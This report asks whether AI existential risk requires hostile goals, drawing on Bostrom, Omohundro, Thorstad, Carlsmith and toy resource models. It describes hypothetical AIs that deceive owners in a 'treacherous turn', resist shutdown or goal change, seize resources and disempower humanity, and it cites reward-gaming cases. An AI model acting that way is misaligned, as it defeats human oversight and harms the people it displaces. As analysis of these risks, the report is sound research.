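# Does existential risk from AI require hostile goals, or only conflict with humans?

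## What is the difference between an AI that is hostile and one that is merely in conflict with us?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The worry dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Killer robots have appeared in science fiction since the 1920s. The risk is now a subject of academic research and politics. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

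In the popular story, a machine becomes conscious, turns against its creators and decides to destroy them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this plot depends on assumptions that the actual mechanisms of harm do not require. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) attributes such stories to a habit of projecting human motives onto things that may not have them. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. We might expect a social species that evolved to have motives such as group loyalty and resentment of free-riders, but an artificial mind need not have them at all.

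Whether an AI must be hostile to cause a catastrophe affects how developers can make it safe. If it must, they can do so by keeping hostile goals out of it. If not, an AI could pass every test for malice and still be dangerous.

Public debate often overlooks this distinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. A leading argument among the pessimists, with 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Some optimists (6 chains) replied that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do such harm, because engineers design it, whereas evolution produced us. These counts come from guests on one podcast, not a survey of experts, and six chains is a small number. But both arguments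 could be correct, because an AI might have no drive to hurt anybody and still have goals with no place for humans. About 40% of the basic disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found between the two camps on existential risk were about cause and effect, and only 11% were about values.

### Goals, indifference and catastrophe

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal; Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, compare such goals to stepping stones, which have no value of their own. One and the same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people want to go on living for its own sake. Bostrom points out that designers could build an AI that places no final value on its survival, and that it would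 often have a reason to survive anyway, because it can do more for its goal if it is still around. (Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power.)

Harm to humans can be an AI's final goal or an instrumental one. An AI might want people dead as an end in itself, or it might kill them because their deaths serve something else it wants. Only the first AI has a hostile final goal, that is, a final goal that humans be harmed, dominated or destroyed. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting an AI's behaviour, because an instrumental reason for harm disappears once the harm is no longer useful.

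An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts this with the hoped-for case of an AI whose final goals correspond in some sense to human goals, such as a final goal of saving humans from harm. Misalignment is a very broad category that includes both an AI that wants to torture people and one that wants only more decimals of pi. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as a separate pathway to extinction. When a terrorist gets an AI system to help design a pathogen, the hostility is the terrorist's rather than the AI's.

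From here on, indifference means giving human welfare no weight, for or against. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses the word for something stronger. It argues that humanity can survive without AI systems being moral saints, because "AI indifference" is enough, meaning that the AI lacks even an instrumental goal of destroying humanity. Such an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or fly off into space and leave us on Earth. It is harmless more or less by definition. An AI that merely gives human welfare no weight might still harm people if they are in its way, and the paper itself says that an AI whose final goals are indifferent to humanity may resist human control.

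That leaves the catastrophe itself. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction, in which no humans are left;
- near-extinction, in which the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny;
- loss of political control, in which AI systems govern but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

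They count the first three as existential but not the last. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction because most of the discussion is about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki define it more broadly, to include cases where humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it, even if everyone stays alive and prosperous.

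In this report, an existential catastrophe is human extinction, near-extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. AI government that people could never undo would be an existential catastrophe even if they lived comfortably under it, but a period of AI government that they could end by voting or negotiating would not. The choice of definition affects the argument about hostility because an AI can take control away from people without hurting them, and it is easier to see why an AI with no ill will would take control than why it would hunt down the last survivors.

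### Hostility, scarcity and control

An AI with a hostile final goal values harm to humans as an end in itself. It may have other goals too, but it would have a reason to attack us even if it had all the energy and computers it could use and nobody was threatening to switch it off. Offering it more resources in return for peace might outweigh that reason but would not remove it.

Parties who have nothing against each other can still come into conflict over resources. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably at odds, because energy used for painting can't also be used for cutting things into cubes. The limited supply of energy creates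 this conflict, even though the goals themselves haven't changed.

In a comparative conflict, one side does better when the other has less, though neither wants the other harmed for its own sake. Yudkowsky applied the idea to humans in a list of statements that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered point by point. A paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, does not hate you, but it could make paperclips out of your atoms, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. Caplan, though a sceptic, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

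Some cases are less exotic. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI developers want to sell AI workers to companies, and that a good AI worker will have the goal of making its company succeed. They add that companies are already in conflict with one another, often in contests where one side's gain is another's loss. Such an AI would work against some humans because other humans wanted it to.

How badly humans fare in such a conflict depends on how capable they are compared with the AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on an AI that wants paperclips in a world where humanity wants to flourish. In this example, the future is some compromise between the two. If the AI is far more competent than we are, the compromise may be poor for us, and the result might be "basically all paperclips".

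Conflict over control can arise even when nothing is scarce. Humans currently expect to be able to correct, retrain and switch off the AI systems they build. An AI that could achieve more of its goal without these interventions has a reason to avoid them that doesn't depend on hating people. AI Impacts describes the extreme case, in which people are a threat to the AI because they oppose what it is trying to do. This conflict is not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an objective that makes no allowance for shutdown may favour resistance, while a different objective, or different constraints on the system, could favour cooperation with the people who want to shut it down.

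Bostrom covers both conflict over control and conflict over resources in a single footnote, where he writes that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The threat is less certain because people are a threat only as long as they can do something to the AI, whereas they are made of matter and live on land whatever happens. So as AI systems become more powerful relative to us, conflict over control should fade, but conflict over resources need not. People could end a conflict over control by giving in, but giving in permanently is disempowerment, which is one of the outcomes they were trying to avoid.

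### A small model

The toy model below uses arithmetic to help show when hostility matters. It was invented for this report, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose an AI and humanity divide 100 units of resources. The AI has r units and humans have h, so r + h = 100. The AI tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

f(r) − a × h

The function f(r) is what the AI gets out of its own resources, measured by its final goal. The number a is how much it minds humans having anything. If a = 0, the AI is indifferent. If a is above zero it is hostile, because every unit in human hands counts as a loss in itself. (If a is below zero, the AI is to some degree benevolent.)

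Humans have 10 units left and the AI has 90. The AI could take the last 10, but taking them has a cost c, which covers the fighting, the damage and the risk of failure. It comes out ahead if

f(100) − f(90) + 10a > c

If an AI has an open-ended goal, one that more resources always serve better, we can set f(r) = r. The human share is worth 10 to an indifferent AI, so it takes the share if it would lose 4 by doing so, but not if it would lose 12. To a hostile AI with a = 0.5, the same share is worth 15, which is 10 for the resources plus 5 for the satisfaction of our not having them, so it takes the share in both cases.

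Now suppose the goal can be satisfied, and f stops rising at r = 80. The AI already has 90 units, so another 10 add nothing. The indifferent AI leaves humans alone even if it would lose only 4 by taking their share. The hostile AI still values taking that share at 5, so it does so despite the loss of 4.

| AI | Cost of taking | Net gain if f(r) = r | Net gain if f stops rising at r = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
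| Indifferent (a = 0) | 4 | +6, takes | −4, leaves |
| Indifferent (a = 0) | 12 | −2, leaves | −12, leaves |
| Hostile (a = 0.5) | 4 | +11, takes | +1, takes |
| Hostile (a = 0.5) | 12 | +3, takes | −7, leaves |

When resources are scarce and easy to take from us, an indifferent AI with an open-ended goal can act just like a hostile one. An observer could not tell them apart by their actions alone. Their behavior differs when taking resources becomes hard or when the AI has enough, because the indifferent AI stops once it has nothing more to gain.

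There is also nothing special about a = 0. With the open-ended goal and a cost of 4, the AI takes the human share unless a is at or below −0.6, so it leaves humans alone only if it cares about them considerably. With a cost of 12, it takes the share only if a is above 0.2, so an AI has to be hostile to be dangerous in that case.

Grace mentions that some goals are easy to satisfy, but Bostrom doubts that a modest goal guarantees modest behaviour, which makes the indifferent AI look worse. His example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but never quite nothing, so f keeps rising slightly instead of becoming flat. Bostrom himself says that this leads to unlimited acquisition only if the AI can acquire resources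 without giving up anything that matters to it. In the model, any real sacrifice would stop it from acquiring more.

The other complication is control, which the model has so far ignored. Suppose that the indifferent AI's goal is still satisfied at 80, but that humans, if left with their 10 units, have a one in ten chance of switching it off and leaving it with nothing. Leaving them alone is now worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to the AI. Taking their share, and with it their ability to interfere, is worth 80 minus the loss from attacking: 76 if the loss is 4, and 68 if it is 12. The AI therefore attacks if the loss is 4, even though it has no use for what it takes. So even when an AI has enough resources to end any conflict over them, it can still be in conflict with humans over control.

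### Is hostility necessary, and is conflict sufficient?

Arguments about AI catastrophe tend to confuse two claims. The first is that catastrophe requires an AI with a hostile final goal. The second is that catastrophe will follow if a powerful AI's goals conflict with ours. The villain story relies on the first claim. People who reject that story often write as though they had established the second claim, but they have not, since both claims could be false.

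The claims that hostility is necessary for catastrophe and that conflict is sufficient for it are both false in the toy model. With an open-ended goal and a cost of 4, the AI takes everything without any hostility, so hostility is not necessary. With a cost of 12, the indifferent AI leaves humans alone even though it would still do better if they had less, so conflict is not sufficient. We can't infer from a toy model which of these cases the real world resembles, but we can use it to see what sort of evidence would count. A single credible route to catastrophe on which nobody has a hostile final goal would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim is much harder to establish, because it has to hold for every conflict of the relevant kind.

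There are some reasons to doubt that conflict with humans is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, which is most of what pessimists usually think a catastrophe requires. It still takes only part of what humans produce, because it does better by leaving them something. This theoretical result depends on assumptions, including that the AI has a use for what people make. AI Impacts points out that corporations also have goals that differ from those of the people around them, and also gather resources and power, so anyone who thinks this is enough for catastrophe needs to explain why corporations have not caused one. One could reply that an AI might be far more capable than any corporation, but the claim is then that conflict and greater capability together are sufficient.

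## How does Bostrom get from a harmless goal to catastrophe?

Bostrom's argument is the best-known attempt to show that a conflict of goals and a large gap in capability would together be enough for catastrophe. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. *The Superintelligent Will* added two theses about goals, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined them with a claim about power.

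### The premises

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but they come to roughly this:

1. The first superintelligence might become powerful enough to take control of the world.
2. It could have almost any final goal, because high intelligence doesn't bring human values with it.
3. Unless its makers take special care, its final goal may well be something simple or arbitrary, such as calculating the digits of pi.
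4. An agent with almost any such goal has reasons to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to itself and its goal.
5. Humans consist of usable matter, need a great deal more of it to live, and might be a threat.
6. So the first superintelligence could easily drive humanity to extinction.

Nothing on this list mentions hatred. In the book, Bostrom also calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", not a certain one, which is a weaker conclusion than people often take it to be. Betz's (2017) formal map of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, keeps this hedge and adds that the explosive growth in machine intelligence leading up to the catastrophe is only a serious possibility.

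The list doesn't state one necessary condition, that the AI's goals give human welfare too little weight to stop it from taking our resources. Otherwise, an AI with a reason to take them could have a stronger reason, such as caring about us, to leave them alone. Bostrom gets this condition from the claim about arbitrary goals, since an AI that cares only about calculating pi doesn't care about people.

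### Can a very intelligent AI have a stupid goal?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system with very little intelligence, which might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

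This thesis only concerns what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is, and it allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare. In 2003 Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect us from other dangers. By 2014 he was more pessimistic about building it safely. He went through a series of apparently safe goals, found a way for each to go wrong, and warned that it is much easier to convince yourself that you have a solution than to find one.

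The danger therefore depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence would probably get an arbitrary goal if nobody made a special effort. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a programmer in a hurry would choose a goal like counting the digits of pi, because it is easy to code, while measuring human flourishing or justice is very hard to code. That argument is much weaker now, because developers of today's leading models don't write in a final goal. They train the models on enormous amounts of human writing, from which the models learn a good deal about human flourishing, though this doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it.

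Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a replacement for Bostrom's premise in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods could give a superintelligence any of an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers can hardly predict or shape which ones it gets. The AI they describe has perhaps ten thousand or ten million strange goals rather than one tidy goal like paperclips, and happy, free, living humans are not the best way to achieve any of them. This premise needs different evidence from Bostrom's because it is about what training produces rather than what programmers would find easy to write.

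### Why would different goals lead to the same behaviour?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. He identified several "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A goal-seeking system would try to understand and improve itself, protect itself from harm and its goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify their own goals.

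Omohundro doubted that simply blocking a drive would work. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considered an AI whose designers have given it a revulsion against changing its own code. The AI could treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to run the improved code for it. He compared the designers' efforts to whacking moles.

Bostrom adopted the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people have no urge to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. His instrumental convergence thesis concerns goals of this kind. An instrumental goal is convergent if reaching it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals in many different circumstances. Bostrom infers that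 such goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's final goals matters most for the question of control. If an AI wants paperclips now and people change it to want something else, there will be fewer paperclips in future. Its present goal therefore gives it a reason to prevent the change. In 2003 Bostrom made the same point about a friendly AI, arguing that someone who is trying to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The same tendency that would keep a friendly AI friendly would therefore also stop us from correcting an AI with bad goals.

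Bostrom argues that an AI would always have reason to acquire more resources, because they are useful for almost everything and advanced technology makes them very easy to obtain. A superintelligence could launch a single probe that copies itself from the material it finds, and the copies would settle much of the reachable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around it and computers to plan for it.

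Bostrom doesn't claim that this applies to every agent. An agent without such technology, or one competing with others of similar power, may find that more resources aren't worth acquiring. He also admits that we don't fully understand the strategic position of a superintelligence that suspects there are others. The thesis is about what would be useful to an agent, and some philosophers, including J. Dmitri Gallow, doubt that we can infer from this what an AI would probably do.

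### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". His argument depends on how quickly the superintelligence's lead over everyone else would grow.

Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction, with the skill and effort going into the system on top and the difficulty of improving it on the bottom. Suppose that people put in a constant effort, c, and that improvement gets easier in proportion to the system's capability, I. Then capability grows at the rate

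dI/dt = cI

and doubles at regular intervals. Bostrom sets the interval at 18 months, roughly in line with the history of computing. Once the AI can do research on itself, its own capability is added to the human effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

When the AI contributes as much as the people do (I = c), growth is twice as fast as it would be without the AI's help. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months. At 18 months the equation gives infinity, so it no longer describes anything physical.

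The explosion comes from assuming that improvement keeps getting easier. If the difficulty stays constant, Bostrom's equation gives ordinary exponential growth, which may be fast or slow. He offered both curves as illustrations and said that nobody knows how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI. He thought a fast or medium takeoff was more likely but did not rule out a slow one.

He then compares the speed of takeoff with the usual gap between rivals. In six technology races of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, the leader was about 1 to 60 months ahead of the nearest follower. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects may go through it at the same time without any of them getting far ahead.

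The cases in between are less obvious. Suppose going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine months until the AI does most of the work of improving itself and three months after that. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the point where its AI does most of that work until month 15. The first project's lead in capability is then much larger than it was at the start, because its rival is still progressing slowly.

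All this concerns intelligence, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book. Bostrom's definitions make the objection harder to see. For example, he counts an AI as having a "superpower" in technology research only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. Such an AI would be powerful, but Davis was questioning whether any AI would meet the definition. Bostrom is more convincing when he argues that an AI could act without a body. An AI that can send messages can recruit or pay people to act for it, and he thinks a single accomplice could be enough.

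### The paperclip case

In the 2014 version of the example, an AI manages a factory's production, and its designers give it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Chen (2014) reports in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom meant the example to expose our habit of thinking of such machines as particularly clever maths nerds.

At first the AI runs the factory well. As it becomes more capable, it works out that it could make far more paperclips with more metal, energy and computers, and that its owners would stop it if they knew what it was planning. So it keeps cooperating while it is weak, because people who trust it will leave it running. When it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The AI then converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and the means of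 making them.

The AI deceives people on this scale only because they would otherwise reduce the number of paperclips, even though the deception looks like malice. Bostrom adds that friendly and unfriendly AIs alike have a reason to behave nicely during testing, so good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence about how a strong one will behave. This makes his argument hard to refute by watching AI systems, since he would expect a long record of good conduct from both kinds. He does mention that an AI is vulnerable to discovery at the moment it realises it needs to hide something, because it has not yet started hiding it.

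In the story, humans come to harm in three ways: as threats, as bystanders and as raw material. Bostrom mentions all three but doesn't treat them as separate arguments, and they depend on different conditions.

People are a threat to the AI if they can switch it off, change its goal or fight it. Bostrom describes a sudden strike in which the AI eliminates the human species and any automatic systems we have made that could oppose its plans. When asked in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, from the Oxford Martin School, why we couldn't just pull the plug, he answered that a superintelligence at large would foresee the attempt and guard against it, and that even the internet, which has no will of its own, has no obvious off-switch. But the better the AI guards against such attempts, the less reason it has to harm people as threats.

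Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why the threat might last longer than that. People who can no longer switch off one superintelligence might still build another, and the first would then have to share the universe with a rival or even lose to it. Preventing this is urgent for the AI because it doesn't control when people will succeed, so it might have to act before it is ready. Even so, it only needs to take away our ability to build advanced AI, which it could do by destroying or seizing chip factories and then watching us closely. That would disempower humanity, and so be an existential catastrophe, but the AI would not have to kill everyone.

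Bostrom writes that if the AI is sure humans can't stop it, it may not target us at all, but we could still die as bystanders. It might cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers, perhaps within days or weeks, and leave us nowhere to live. Humans have wiped out many species in much the same way, by clearing land for other purposes. The AI would only need to want the planet's surface and not care enough about what lives there.

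The idea of humans as raw material is the most famous of the three. Yudkowsky's line about an AI that neither hates nor loves you but has a use for your atoms comes from a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The line describes indifference very well, but it offers a weak motive for killing people. In a note, Bostrom estimates the dry mass of all human bodies at about 100 billion kilograms. The world's ants have between 3 and 30 times as much, and both are a tiny part of the Earth. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth.

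The bystander route is the strongest of the three, because an AI would gain much more from taking over the land, water and sunlight we depend on than it could from our bodies, and we would die either way. Croplands and pastures cover about 35% of ice-free land, according to the same note.

### What does the argument need instead of hostility?

In place of a hostile final goal, Bostrom's argument needs an open-ended goal, very little weight on human welfare, and overwhelming power.

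Making as many paperclips as possible is clearly an open-ended goal. Bostrom tries to show that many goals which look limited would lead to the same behaviour. If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to keep making more. If the goal is exactly a million, it can keep checking them forever, like the AI with its 32 paperclips. A target of anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, because some doubt always remains. Another of his examples, which goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is an AI that turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such disaster, but this doesn't count against the example, because the AI in it has the proof as its final goal and enough power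 to take whatever might help.

Bostrom also considers an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. He objects that the first such plan it finds might be the most extreme one. That is possible, so the design doesn't guarantee safety, but the possibility alone is no reason to expect the extreme plan.

Bostrom's condition that the AI can gain extra resources without losing anything it cares about is hard to meet. Suppose the AI has made its million paperclips and puts the chance that it has failed at one in a billion. Taking over the world to check could improve its chances by a billionth at most. If the takeover had even a one in a million chance of ending with the paperclips destroyed, it would be a thousand times more likely to ruin the AI's success than to secure it. The AI should then not attempt a takeover, unless it thinks that leaving humans in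 charge is even riskier. A limited goal becomes dangerous in this way only when the AI is so powerful that it risks nothing by acting.

An AI could care about something close to human welfare and still ruin us. Bostrom imagines one whose final goal is to make us smile, and which paralyses our faces into permanent smiles. Another wants to make us happy and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Unlike the paperclip maker, these AIs have goals that are about people, and they might even keep us alive forever. But they give no weight to most of what makes a human life worth living, and with enough power they would end humanity's control over its future. If an AI did care about our actual welfare, even a little, that might be enough to save us, depending on how much it had to give up to spare us.

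Of the three conditions, power matters most to the argument. An AI that would have instrumental reasons to take everything if it were dominant has the same reasons to cooperate, trade and obey while it is weak. Bostrom accepts that we might be able to arrange things so that an AI that cares only about calculating pi does best by promoting human welfare. He worries that it would turn on us as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying us than by working with us. If no AI ever gets into that position, because many AIs and humans hold one another in check, his argument fails as it stands. Anyone who still expected catastrophe would need to explain how it could happen among rivals of comparable strength.

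### Couldn't a superintelligence see that its goal is pointless?

Many people doubt that an AI could outwit all of humanity and never ask whether paperclips are worth making. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turn this doubt into an argument in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

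Müller and Cannon think that an AI could escape our control only if it had general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a goal and consider whether to pursue it. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If "intelligence" has the general sense throughout the argument, the thesis fails, and if it has the instrumental sense, we have no reason to think that the AI would be beyond our control. Müller and Cannon conclude only that this argument doesn't show AI to be dangerous, not that AI is safe.

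They illustrate the difference with an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. An instrumentally intelligent player could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it might rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that its chances would improve if it killed all humans. Unlike a generally intelligent player, it could not consider whether it is more honourable to win by playing well, or whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

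Bostrom can answer that he uses only one sense of the word "intelligence". He thinks an AI would become powerful through strategy, persuasion, hacking, research, making money and improving itself, all of which are forms of skill at getting things done. Some of them do require an understanding of morality. To manipulate people, the AI would have to know what they find honourable and what would outrage them. But a con artist knows these things too, and the knowledge doesn't make him honest. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI can consider any moral question, but the answer need not change what it wants.

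Bostrom's 2003 paper explains that the AI probably wouldn't find a reason to give up its goal, because an agent judges its options, including changing its goal, by the goals it has at the time. If the Go player considers whether to stop caring about Go, it will notice that it would then win fewer games, so reflection alone gives it no reason to stop.

Some philosophers would say that such an agent is irrational. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Perhaps this is irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, and skill at planning is what would make an AI dangerous. Bostrom also doesn't have to deny that there are objective moral truths. Even if those truths would motivate any fully rational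 agent, an AI might lack whatever it takes to be motivated by them and still be better than us at everything else.

The charge of equivocation therefore fails.

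## Does the usefulness of power show that an AI would seize it at our expense?

Another step in Bostrom's argument is easier to attack. He infers what an agent would probably pursue from what would be useful to it, but people often decide not to pursue useful things because getting them would mean giving up too much or doing something wrong.

Later versions of the argument take the same step, usually with "power" in place of Bostrom's five instrumental goals. A leading version is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). By 2070, the argument goes, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost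 all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. None of these premises requires an AI to be hostile, but the case for them depends heavily on the idea that power is useful for nearly everything.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals.
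- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Something can help realize one of an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, because an agent usually has other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, which gives him a reason to rob a bank. He still wouldn't rob one tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because his concern for fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare gives him better reasons not to.

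Catastrophic goal pursuit is a further claim, about how far an agent would go in pursuing a goal. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes for a pay cheque every month. Far fewer people would seriously harm others for money, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. They would probably fail if they tried, but Thorstad thinks most people also find world domination rather unappealing. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a state seeking power needn't destroy all its rivals, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

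The bank robbery example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, but it doesn't show what an AI would do. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he has scruples, which a paperclip maximizer lacks. He accepts this, and argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AIs will care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power. Whether they would depends on how badly misaligned they are.

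### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to take over the world. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be severe enough to do so. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to how bad some kinds of human disempowerment would be. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success at it outweighs the badness of disempowering us.

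The earlier toy model can illustrate both. With an open-ended goal and a cost of 4, its AI leaves our 10 units alone only if a, which measures how much it minds our having anything, is −0.6 or lower. An AI with a = −0.1 is a case of underweighting. It cares about us a little, but it takes our share because doing so is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to it, more than the cost of 4.

Suppose a is −0.6, so the AI leaves us alone, but it then learns to get three times as much out of every unit. Taking the human share is now worth 30 − 6 = 24, and the AI would take it even if its losses from doing so tripled to 12. It cares about us as much as before, but its other goal now outweighs that concern because the AI has so much more to gain.

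Neither AI wants harm to people as an end in itself. Indifference is the extreme case of giving our interests too little weight. So Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require a remarkable lack of concern for us, not hostility, and that nobody has given us good reason to expect that lack of concern.

Pessimists usually expect such a lack of concern to come from training. Developers may reward an AI for something that isn't quite what they want. One simple AI, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI may also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. Another AI learned to open chests with keys, but it came to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

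Thorstad doesn't dispute these cases, but he doubts that such mistakes will grow to the necessary size in more capable systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model. It refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. Unlike the AI with the bucket, which couldn't interpret what its designers meant by their reward, a language model can interpret a request to cure cancer largely as people mean it.

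GPT-4o's answer is a good reply to the worry that a superintelligence would take instructions absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because GPT-4o was answering a question about what it would do, not deciding whether to do it. An AI with terrible goals could give the same answer, and Thorstad himself accepts that such an AI would have reason to hide its goals.

He also sets the bar higher than his opponents need. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith needs only some misaligned systems to seek power on a large scale. If one AI in fifty had the wrong goals and nothing could stop it, the good character of the other forty-nine wouldn't save us. (If the forty-nine could stop it, their character would matter a great deal.)

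### Does the mathematics show that AIs will seek power?

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and gets a reward that depends on its current state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

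For example, suppose an AI has two buttons. One switches it off for good. The other lets it choose between three permanent occupations: sorting parcels, playing chess and writing poems. The AI's reward depends only on which of the four states it ends up in, and we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Each state then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. The AI should switch itself off only if being off has the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times in four.

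The draws don't have to be independent. Any four different rewards, say 5, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 5 goes to being off in 6 of them and to one of the occupations in the other 18.

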